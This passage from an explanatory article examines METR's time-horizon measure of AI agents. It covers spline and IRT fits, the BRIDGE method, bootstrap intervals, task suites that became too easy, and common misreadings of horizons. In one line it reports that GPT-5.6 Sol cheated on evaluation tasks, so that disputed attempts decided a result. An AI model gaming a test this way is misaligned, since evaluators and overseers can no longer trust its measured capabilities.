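The fitted spline is close to a straight line except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold gain in time horizon within that stretch is therefore a smaller advance than a gain from 30 minutes to five hours. Suppose, for illustration, that making a task ten times longer normally divides an agent's odds of success by ten, but divides them by only 1.5 between 3 and 30 minutes. An agent with a three-minute horizon would pass 40% of 30-minute tasks, and would need to raise that to 50% to reach a 30-minute horizon. An agent with a 30-minute horizon would pass only 9% of five-hour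 tasks, and would need to raise that to 50% to reach a five-hour horizon.

The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the spline and the straight line give nearly the same curve.

### Two plots for checking the scale

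Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots with any set of time horizons.

The time-to-difficulty plot shows each task as a point, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. The spline runs through the points. A dashed reference line rises about 0.71 standard deviations in difficulty for each standard deviation in log time, the slope at which human time accounts for half the variance in difficulty. Where the spline is clearly flatter than this line, human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

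The points look somewhat tidier than the raw results because the model estimates each task's difficulty partly from the AI systems' attempts and partly from a prediction based on the task's length. This pulls the points towards the spline, most strongly for tasks where the AI results provide little evidence. Plotting difficulties that IRT estimated without using human time would be a stricter check.

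The conditional success plot shows the predicted success rate of successive AI systems against their release dates, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines are far apart, task length makes a large difference to success. In the spline version, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly touch, so a rise from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon comes with little change in success at any length. A version based on a shared-slope logistic curve would not show this, because that formula puts the same distance between any two lines whose task lengths differ by the same factor.

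Both plots will be more useful as suites gain longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would hide another flat stretch there.

### How the spline scored against the logistic curve

Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates on task families left out of the fit. Their baseline was the shared-slope logistic curve rather than METR's standard fit. They compared it with the IRT model and with a simpler model that puts the same kind of spline into METR's formula. Their published scores therefore don't directly give either model's margin over the standard fit.

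Nguyen and Fithian used four scores. Two measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities across the whole curve, and the other two measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. The penalty for failure is four times as large because failures should be a quarter as common as successes at the horizon length. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in all.

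Both spline models fit better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The measures reuse the same results and overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be. Most of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance. The result is evidence for the flat stretch, but it gives little reason to revise the horizons of recent models.

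Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities from their IRT model, after rescaling, almost reproduce METR's published horizons for the leading systems, with an R² of 0.996. Their own time horizons match METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on the suite well even where its minutes are wrong. For example, a published horizon of five minutes can place an old model correctly relative to other models even if five minutes is not the task length at which that model succeeded half the time.

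The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses IRT, across many benchmarks, but leaves its scale without a human unit.

### BRIDGE: from AI results to human time

Once difficulty and human time are on the same chart, one can read it in the other direction. *BRIDGE*, a February 2026 paper mainly by researchers at the Mila institute in Quebec, predicts how long people would need for a task from which AI models pass it. This could save much of the cost of timing people. The method has four steps:

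1. Collect pass-or-fail results for many models on METR's 170 TH1.0 tasks and four other benchmarks. About half of the possible combinations of model and task have a result.
2. Fit a two-parameter IRT model to all the results together. This gives every task a difficulty and a discrimination, and every model an ability.
3. Draw a straight line through METR's tasks, with estimated difficulty on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other.
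4. Use that line to convert the difficulty of the other benchmarks' tasks into human time.

The line fits METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. If a task on the line takes people ten minutes, one three units harder should take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes.

The other benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (security challenges), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations). Two of them have human times that BRIDGE's predictions can be checked against. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the annotators' time categories and matched them better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made after reading the task descriptions.

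On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time, but the R² was only 0.45, so the predictions explained less than half of the variation between tasks. The recorded times come from the first people to solve each challenge, who are probably faster than METR's typical baseliner. The researchers left out every task that no model had solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate how hard such a task is. BRIDGE therefore can't replace human baselines for tasks beyond the reach of current models, which are the ones evaluators most need to time.

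The flat stretch is another problem, because if tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, their lengths can't be inferred from their difficulty. BRIDGE's predictions for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval centre on 4 to 15 minutes, in the middle of that range.

The researchers then used the same line to convert the models' abilities into time horizons. They estimate that the best model's 50% horizon was roughly two hours in late 2025 and that horizons had doubled about every six months. They rank Claude Opus 4.5 first, so their estimate for it is less than half of METR's 4 hours 49 minutes. They estimate an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for the leading models, compared with METR's 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Unlike the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon depends on both the model's ability and the tasks' discrimination, which varies a lot. For a task one unit easier than a model's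 ability, the predicted success rate is 98% with the discrimination they report for METR's tasks, but 75% with GDPval's.

### The danger of circularity

The growth rate in *BRIDGE* depends on METR's data, because the line in step 3 comes entirely from METR's tasks and human times. If METR's ratings for long tasks are double what they should be, BRIDGE's predictions for tasks of similar difficulty will be too high as well. *BRIDGE* is therefore wrong to present its growth rate as independent validation of METR's trend.

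The paper's argument for a straight line also relies partly on METR's result. It assumes that ability rises steadily over time, adds METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially, and concludes that ability must be proportional to the logarithm of human time. Exponential growth is therefore not a new finding when it comes from a method based on this reasoning. The good fit on METR's tasks is separate evidence for the line, and results from other benchmarks add new information about the newer models. But those results can support METR's growth rate only if the line also holds on those benchmarks.

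A deeper problem is that using BRIDGE's predicted times as task lengths is circular. BRIDGE predicts a long human time for a task because models fail it, so models will necessarily do worse on tasks with long predicted times. The results would seem to strongly support the time-horizon method even if human time were unrelated to difficulty for AI.

BRIDGE's predictions could be wrong in either direction. The problem from METR's own software project that called only for simple comments took a maintainer minutes, but BRIDGE would predict a long task because the models always failed it. If developers train their models heavily on one benchmark, its tasks will look easy, and BRIDGE will predict that people can do them quickly even if they can't.

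BRIDGE is most useful for rough estimates on work similar to METR's tasks, for example to decide which tasks are worth paying people to attempt. An evaluator who wants to publish a horizon for a new benchmark should time people on a random sample of its tasks, including some that every model fails, and compare those times with BRIDGE's predictions.

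## Stating the uncertainty and recognising when the tasks are too easy

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Much of that width comes from the small number of tasks, and the interval widens quickly once an agent passes most of the long ones.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

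The interval estimates how much the horizon would change if METR built another suite of the same kind and ran the agent again. METR can't afford to do that for every model, so it imitates new suites by drawing at random from the one it has. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. METR's version is hierarchical, which means that it draws at several levels:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the suite, about 80 in TH1.1. Every draw is from the full list, so some families come up more than once and others not at all.
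2. For each of these families, draw as many tasks as the family has, again allowing repeats.
3. For each of these tasks, draw as many attempts as the agent made, again allowing repeats.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit the logistic curve to the new data and record the horizon.
5. Repeat this many times and sort the horizons by length. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. With 1,000 repeats, that leaves out the 25 shortest horizons and the 25 longest.

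With 80 families, each resample leaves out about 37% of them on average, so the horizon will vary a lot between resamples if it depends heavily on a few families.

Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow. Suppose an agent tries ten unrelated two-hour tasks six times each, always passing five of them and always failing the other five. Redrawing the attempts would give an interval of zero width, because all six results for a task are the same. Redrawing the tasks gives success rates from 20 to 80 percent in most resamples, which is more realistic because another ten tasks could easily have suited the agent better or worse. Drawing whole families first also accounts for similar tasks, such as the crossword puzzles, which an agent tends to pass or fail together.

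### What the interval leaves out

The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, according to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. It often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty, but it treats each task length as exact, even though many lengths come from one or two baselines or from a researcher's estimate.

ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in task lengths to the calculation, which made the intervals 14% wider. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's interval on TH1.1 would grow from 117–480 minutes to about 106–530. The effect is small because random errors across more than 200 tasks partly cancel out.

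Errors that affect all the task lengths in the same way don't cancel out, and resampling doesn't reveal them. In the same re-analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes anywhere from an hour and a half to more than eight hours.

The interval also leaves out any uncertainty about the choice of scaffold and the logistic shape of the curve. It applies only to tasks like those in the suite, so a narrow interval is no evidence of how well the agent would do in another field.

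### Errors that models share

All models attempt the same tasks, so many of the errors in their horizon estimates go in the same direction. If a task rated at four hours takes people only two, every model that passes it gets too much credit. These shared errors partly cancel out when an evaluator compares two models.

Suppose shared errors can make a horizon wrong by a factor of about two, and errors specific to each model by about a third. Each horizon is then uncertain by a factor of about 2.1. The shared errors cancel out in the ratio between two models' horizons, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of only 1.5. Treating all the errors as independent would overstate that factor as 2.9.

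Two models can therefore differ reliably even if their intervals overlap. The same is true of one model tested under two conditions. GPT-4o's intervals on METR's two software platforms, 4.2 to 18.1 minutes in Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes in Inspect, mostly overlap. METR still found a significant difference by comparing the scores task by task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

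METR draws its resamples separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how uncertain a comparison is. To compare two agents, an evaluator should apply each resample to both, calculate the ratio of their horizons, and take the percentiles of that ratio.

For the same reason, shared errors distort the trend less than they distort individual horizons, although this is less true when the errors differ between short and long tasks.

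### How much TH1.1 changed the horizons

The switch from TH1.0 to TH1.1 in January 2026 was a practical test of how much the choice of tasks matters. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. These figures predate the March correction of the regularisation mistake.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
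| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new estimates in the table lie within the old intervals except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower end of 4.0. This version had seemed clearly better than the March one on TH1.0, where its horizon was more than 50% longer, but the two are practically equal on TH1.1.

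Staying within the old intervals is also a fairly easy test. As METR acknowledges, the intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. One would therefore expect smaller changes than the intervals allow.

The measured gap between old and new models changed more than one might expect from the shared-error argument. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 version on TH1.0 and 61 times on TH1.1, a difference of more than one doubling. GPT-4's horizon estimate depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours, so the two estimates share fewer errors than those for models of the same generation.

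The change of tasks affected the recent trend in particular. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR used the TH1.0 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations, so the two results were bound to be similar. Results from both sets of tasks are evidence of rapid exponential growth, but the exact doubling time in recent years still depends on which tasks are used.

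### Public and private tasks

Removing a few tasks can change a model's measured horizon as much as adding many. Leaving out the 34 public tasks in TH1.1 reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of the five, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 25% success rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 97%. On the task of repairing a language model with scrambled word embeddings, for example, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%. METR considers these successes probably legitimate, so there is no strong reason to discard them, but this one kind of task adds almost five hours to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

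The effect is larger when combined with other reasonable choices. METR also applied its correction for noise in the task lengths to the private tasks alone, which reduced the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. With three other curve shapes, the horizon was between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. These results still fit METR's conclusion that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within the confidence interval, but only just, because the interval starts at about 5 hours.

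### The objection about 14 tasks

METR's TH1.0 has 170 tasks, of which 14 take people between one and four hours. The Decoder, referring to a critique by Shashwat Goel, writes that the test covers only 14 samples, which is wrong if taken literally. The objection is that a widely read chart depended on a handful of tasks, because many of the leading models of 2025 had horizons in the one-to-four-hour range.

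The main reply is that the curve is fitted to all the tasks, so failures on eight-hour tasks and successes on ten-minute tasks also help locate where it crosses 50%. By a rough calculation, if an evaluator had only 14 two-hour tasks, and an agent always passed half of them and always failed the rest, its success rate would be uncertain by about 26 percentage points in each direction. With a slope of 0.85, that would make the horizon uncertain by a factor of about four. METR's interval for GPT-5 on TH1.0 extends only a factor of two in each direction, so tasks of other lengths supply most of the precision.

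The small number of tasks doesn't invalidate the interval, because the bootstrap accounts for it. The interval is wide when few tasks are near the horizon, and readers who look only at the dots on the chart miss this.

But the reply has two limits. Tasks far from the horizon help locate it only if the fitted curve has the right shape, and other shapes give different results. The estimate also depends heavily on a few tasks, so training a model on similar problems could raise its horizon by more than its general ability. The bootstrap wouldn't detect this because it assumes that the suite is a random sample of the work. METR keeps most tasks private, which reduces the risk, but a developer can train on similar tasks without having the exact ones.

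### When the agent passes nearly everything

An evaluator can estimate an agent's time horizon only if the agent passes some tasks and fails others. When failures become rare, the evaluator can still tell that the horizon is above a certain length, but not how far above.

Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten unrelated ones of eight hours each. An agent tries each of them once, and the slope is known to be 1. The table shows what these ten results alone would imply:

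| Passes | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 8 hours | 1.8 to 35 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 32 hours | 6 to 310 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 72 hours | 10 to 3,200 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate | At least 18 hours |

The lower end rises steadily as the agent improves, from about two hours to 18. The upper end rises much faster, until it is no longer finite. A perfect score therefore still gives a lower bound on the agent's time horizon, but no upper bound.

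METR's task suites gradually came close to being too easy. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On TH1.0, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimated horizon, and METR attributed this to noise from limited data. TH1.1 had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end fell to about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate.

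The improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a few weeks later, solved some of the hardest tasks in the new suite. The upper end of its interval is 5.5 times its estimated horizon, and the lower end is less than half the estimate. Lee points out that this horizon is about twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody can tell from such data whether progress had really sped up. Errors shared between the models help less in this comparison, because the shortage of failures affects the strongest model most.

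The upper end of the bootstrap interval is unstable when an agent's failures on long tasks come from only a few task families. Suppose they all come from three of the suite's 80 families. About 5% of the resamples will contain none of these families. In those resamples the agent has no failures on long tasks, so the estimated horizon can become extremely long. The interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of horizons, so its upper end is likely to come from one of these resamples. If the failures came from five families, fewer than 1% of the resamples would miss all of them, and the upper end would come from a resample that includes some of the failures.

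In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its page of current estimates that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. "At least 16 hours" probably means that the fitted horizon was above the range METR trusted. It is not a statistical lower limit, since the interval extends well below 16 hours.

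The upper end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower end, compared with 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6. The narrower interval doesn't make it a better measurement, because a bootstrap can only redraw tasks that are in the suite. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so resampling can't show how the model would do on a 60-hour task.

The suite's longest tasks take people almost twice as long as the 16-hour limit, but an agent with a 16-hour horizon should still pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks if it has the shared slope of 0.84, and about 41% if it has Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6. So the suite has no tasks that such an agent almost always fails. Its success rate would fall to 20% only on tasks of about 83 hours with the steeper slope and 160 hours with the flatter one. To measure a 16-hour horizon as well as the suite once measured a one-hour horizon, METR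 would need tasks that take people two to four working weeks.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR responded with the longer TH2 tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially in the updated results. The working-week horizon that Faisal relayed for recent models is consistent with this, but without an uncertainty interval, readers can't tell how well the new tasks limit the estimate from above.

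An evaluator would estimate such task lengths because timing people on them is expensive. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.84 should pass 20% of tasks that take people 208 hours, or about five working weeks. Three successful baselines for one such task would take about 1,250 hours of work if half of the attempts failed, and would cost $125,000 at $100 an hour. Thirty tasks of this length would cost nearly $4 million.

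The longer tasks should solve part of the problem, because strong agents can fail them and failures limit the horizon estimate from above. The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 tightened the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in this way, even though most of the long tasks had only estimated lengths. Longer tasks should also make it possible to rank the leading models again, since they all face the same tasks.

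They do less to establish the horizon in hours. If researchers overestimate the length of the longest tasks by 50%, horizons in that range will be 50% too long. The interval will not reflect this error, and adding more tasks would narrow it around the wrong value. The error would also look like progress, equivalent to more than two months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months.

Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of the November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes robustness checks, an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, and another on time horizon diagnostics, which Fithian had recommended six weeks earlier. These diagnostics can show whether success keeps falling as the rated length increases, but finding out whether a task rated at 200 hours would really take a person 100 or 400 would require timing people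 on at least a sample of the longest tasks.

Until there are enough such baselines, a horizon of about 40 hours is best treated as evidence that an agent is well beyond the range of TH1.1. It is weaker evidence that the tasks the agent completes half the time would take people a week, rather than three days or two weeks.

### When to report only a lower bound

Several signs suggest that a suite has become too easy to give a useful upper limit:

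- The fitted curve predicts a high success rate on the longest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts about 37% on a 30-hour task. A figure below 20% would be much safer.
- The interval extends beyond the longest task in the suite, as it does for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.
- The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end, measured as a ratio.
- The failures on long tasks come from only a few task families. An evaluator can count these families directly, and should be wary if there are fewer than about five.
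- Leaving out a small group of tasks changes the horizon by a third or more.
- The horizon falls when the evaluator changes failures on very easy tasks into successes.
- The treatment of a few disputed attempts decides the result, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

An interval that extends beyond the longest task is a reason to look more closely at the fit, and so is having few failures on long tasks. If both occur, the evaluator should report a lower bound and leave the model out of any calculation of recent growth that needs an exact horizon.

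The lower end of the 95% interval is the natural figure to use. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would give a 50% horizon of at least 5 hours on TH1.1. That is far less striking than 12 hours, but it still holds after leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise in the task lengths.

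## Reading and reporting a time horizon correctly

MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's summary, blames the complexity of METR's measures for the frequent misreadings of its chart. The name is also misleading. "Time" wrongly suggests the agent's own running time, and "horizon" wrongly suggests that the agent can do every task shorter than the limit and none that are longer. The name also leaves out the success rate, the kind of work and the people whose time METR measured, as do many sentences written about it. GPT-5 is a convenient example, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1.0.

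### "GPT-5 can work alone for two hours"

Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* wrongly says that METR's chart shows "how long you can reasonably expect an AI system to keep working" before it gets stuck or needs help. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* makes the same mistake when it gives METR's question as "How long can the model keep working on its own?" It also starts the curve at about two minutes for the GPT-2 era, 60 times METR's estimate of two seconds.

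The hours in a time horizon refer to how long tasks take humans. GPT-5 might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for many hours and fail it.

Time horizon is easy to confuse with running time because AI companies publish claims about how long their models can run. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* cites Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, building a complete workplace chat app. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model it tested that year, was about five hours. Both figures can be correct, because a program can run for 30 hours on work that would take a person far more or far less time.

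A correct way to report GPT-5's time horizon is "GPT-5 has about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, however long GPT-5 itself takes."

### "The longest task GPT-5 can complete takes two hours"

Even specialists make this mistake. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes METR's results, still stated that a model's duration depends on "the longest task that the model can complete". Further down the page, Epoch AI correctly describes the horizon as the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

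An agent's time horizon can be much shorter than the longest task it has completed. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. The longest completed task also depends on luck and on the number of attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing an eight-hour task on each attempt, and gets six attempts at each of ten such tasks. If the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of passing at least once. A single pass would make its longest completed task eight hours, even though it fails 19 out of 20 attempts at that length.

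A time horizon is a point on a curve fitted to tasks of every length. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, which may well be true but doesn't follow from a 16-hour horizon. GPT-5's horizon could be reported as "The curve fitted to GPT-5's results falls to 50% at a task length of 2 hours 17 minutes."

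### "GPT-5 can do anything shorter, and every two-hour task is a coin flip"

A model's success rate rises gradually as tasks get shorter, so it can still fail tasks well below its horizon. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, predicts failure in about one of every 11 attempts at 15-minute tasks.

On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The average is close to 50%, but it is also wrong to treat each task as a coin flip, and someone who uses the agent repeatedly would notice the difference. The table assumes that the agent passes the mixed tasks half the time.

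| | Every task a coin flip | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Passes a given task twice in a row | 25% | 42% |
| Passes a given task at least once in six attempts | 98% | 66% |

Trying again therefore helps less than it would if each attempt were a coin flip, because the agent keeps failing about a third of the tasks however often it tries. But an agent that has just passed a task has more than a 50% chance of passing it again. A team with one recurring job learns more from running the agent on that job five or six times than from the horizon.

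An accurate summary would be that GPT-5 passes about half of its attempts at METR's two-hour tasks, but always passes some of these tasks and never passes others.

### "AI can do any two-hour job half the time"

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis quote a prediction from Twitter that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a similar leap. Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results generalised to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Many readers took this to mean AGI in five years, dropping both the condition and the word "software". The headline of Faisal's November 2026 article, about a week's worth of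 human work, specifies neither the kind of work nor the success rate.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* shows that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. METR took nine existing benchmarks, worked out how long their tasks take people, and fitted similar curves to published AI scores. The best models of 2025 had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs and websites.

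Some of these benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.87 with natural logarithms, and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. A simplified calculation for OSWorld, the test of desktop programs, treats all its tasks as equally long:

1. The median task took people 112 seconds. Only about 72% of the human attempts succeeded, so METR divides the times by 0.72 to allow for the failures, which gives about 155 seconds.
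2. The best system in spring 2025 passed 42.5% of the tasks, so its odds of success were 0.425 / 0.575, or 0.74.
3. The horizon is 155 × 0.74^(1/0.87), or about 110 seconds.

That is one-sixtieth of o3's 110 minutes on METR's suite. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is fairly noisy, and assuming a slope adds to the error. The ratio also dates from 2025. Leading agents now pass around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, so the gap may be quite different today.

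A short time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent loses track of what it is doing on longer tasks. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a weakness in one skill that can make an agent fail even a very short task. METR notes that inaccurate clicking might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

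A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of work, such as answering questions about videos. A longer video doesn't make a question much harder, and a person can skip to the relevant part. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend puts the point where it answers half the questions correctly beyond 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of video. METR left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

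Horizons for physical work are even further from the software figures. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours on METR's software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a reported horizon should name the field, as in "GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks."

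### "GPT-5 matches two hours of an experienced employee's work"

The fair comparison is with a new hire or freelance contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the particular project. These newcomers are not beginners, and METR notes that most of its baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

On four problems from METR's own software, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If the same ratio held for a task rated at 2 hours 17 minutes, a maintainer would take about 8 to 27 minutes.

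Employees ask questions, receive feedback and work with colleagues, but none of METR's tasks involve a conversation with a person. METR notes that this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or that it can do so with no guidance.

It is fairer to say that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing a self-contained task that would take a capable contractor, new to the project, about two hours.

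### "Anything under two hours can go to the agent"

Banyan Hill moves quickly from hours of "persistence" to AI coworkers who can take over people's work. Whether it pays to hand over a task depends on more than its length. Suppose a person needs t hours to do the task and c hours to instruct the agent and check the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, her expected time is:

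c + (1 − p) × t

Handing a task to an agent saves time on average only if c, the time spent on instructions and checking, is less than p × t, where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person would take to do the task. For a two-hour task at the agent's 50% horizon, instructions and checking must take less than an hour. A program with good automatic tests may take minutes to check. A two-hour security review can take another two hours to check, because the only way to find what the agent missed is to do the review again, so it would be quicker not to use the agent.

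By the same formula, it can be worth giving an agent tasks far beyond its horizon. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, letting it try saves time on average as long as instructions and checking take less than 1.6 hours. But the calculation assumes that the person notices every failure and that a failure does no damage. METR writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

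Doubling an agent's horizon also doesn't double how much work it automates. With the shared slope of 0.84, doubling the horizon raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 64% on tasks as long as the old horizon, and from 85% to 91% on tasks an eighth that long. METR adds that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. If eight ten-minute interruptions become four 20-minute ones, the person helping saves no time.

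A careful writer could say, "GPT-5 passes about half of its attempts at METR's two-hour tasks, so giving it one of these tasks saves time only if the result is quick to check."

### Marcus on the 50% level

In May 2026, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary level. His objection is strongest against readers who take the horizon to mean that they can safely delegate tasks to an agent. METR's practical answer is that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks and fewer faulty ones.

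This explains why METR publishes no 99% horizon, but not why readers should pay most attention to the 50% one. The 80% horizon is also available and is much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives it as four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. Anyone writing about dependable work should quote the 80% figure, or both. Witkin warns that readers can make too much of the 80% horizons as well, because requiring a higher success rate doesn't make the tasks more realistic.

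Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. He doubts that Mythos could watch a new two-hour Hollywood film and discuss its plot sensibly, but METR's video results show that a video's length is a poor guide to how hard questions about it are for AI. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, not to larger models. He may be right, and that would matter for forecasts, but it isn't an objection to the measurement. A time horizon describes the whole agent, including its tools, and doesn't show which part improved.

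### Why hour-long horizons did not bring hour-long automation

In spring 2025, the best models had 50% horizons of one to two hours. Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people were still writing their own emails when most emails take less than an hour to write.

The essay's main explanation is that horizons depend heavily on the field. Researchers testing on chess would have credited the computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days, but nobody would have expected those computers to do a day's office work. The chess estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time.

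Reliability is another reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is one hour at a 50% success rate but about 15 minutes at 80%, and a simple extrapolation puts it below one minute at 99%. Epoch AI concedes that the success rate needed for ordinary work is unclear, and that the human baseliners also failed about half of the one-hour tasks, though often for reasons that don't apply to AI.

The essay also argues that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. An AI answering an email about a possible job would have to know whether the recipient is interested and when they are free. An AI following up on a project would need to know what the people involved had said to each other. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would raise serious privacy and security problems.

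This last explanation is the most convincing one for email. Models were already good at writing, and few emails need a 99% success rate, but the models lacked the kind of information that METR includes in its task instructions. Missing context also explains why cutting work into small pieces doesn't solve the problem. An AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the economy, because someone would have to pass the right context from each task to the next and work out which task had caused a failure.

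More recent figures also suggest a wide gap between tests and everyday work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on AI laboratories' own tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### "Claude Opus 4.6 is twice as capable as GPT-5.2"

AI companies have competed to beat one another's time horizons, according to The Indian Express, and people try to explain each new record. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, wrote that the 50% horizon rose from 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in 56 days, equivalent to doubling every 49 days. He calculated that the new figure was within the normal variation around the trend, but still took the rise as a sign that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in architecture or training.

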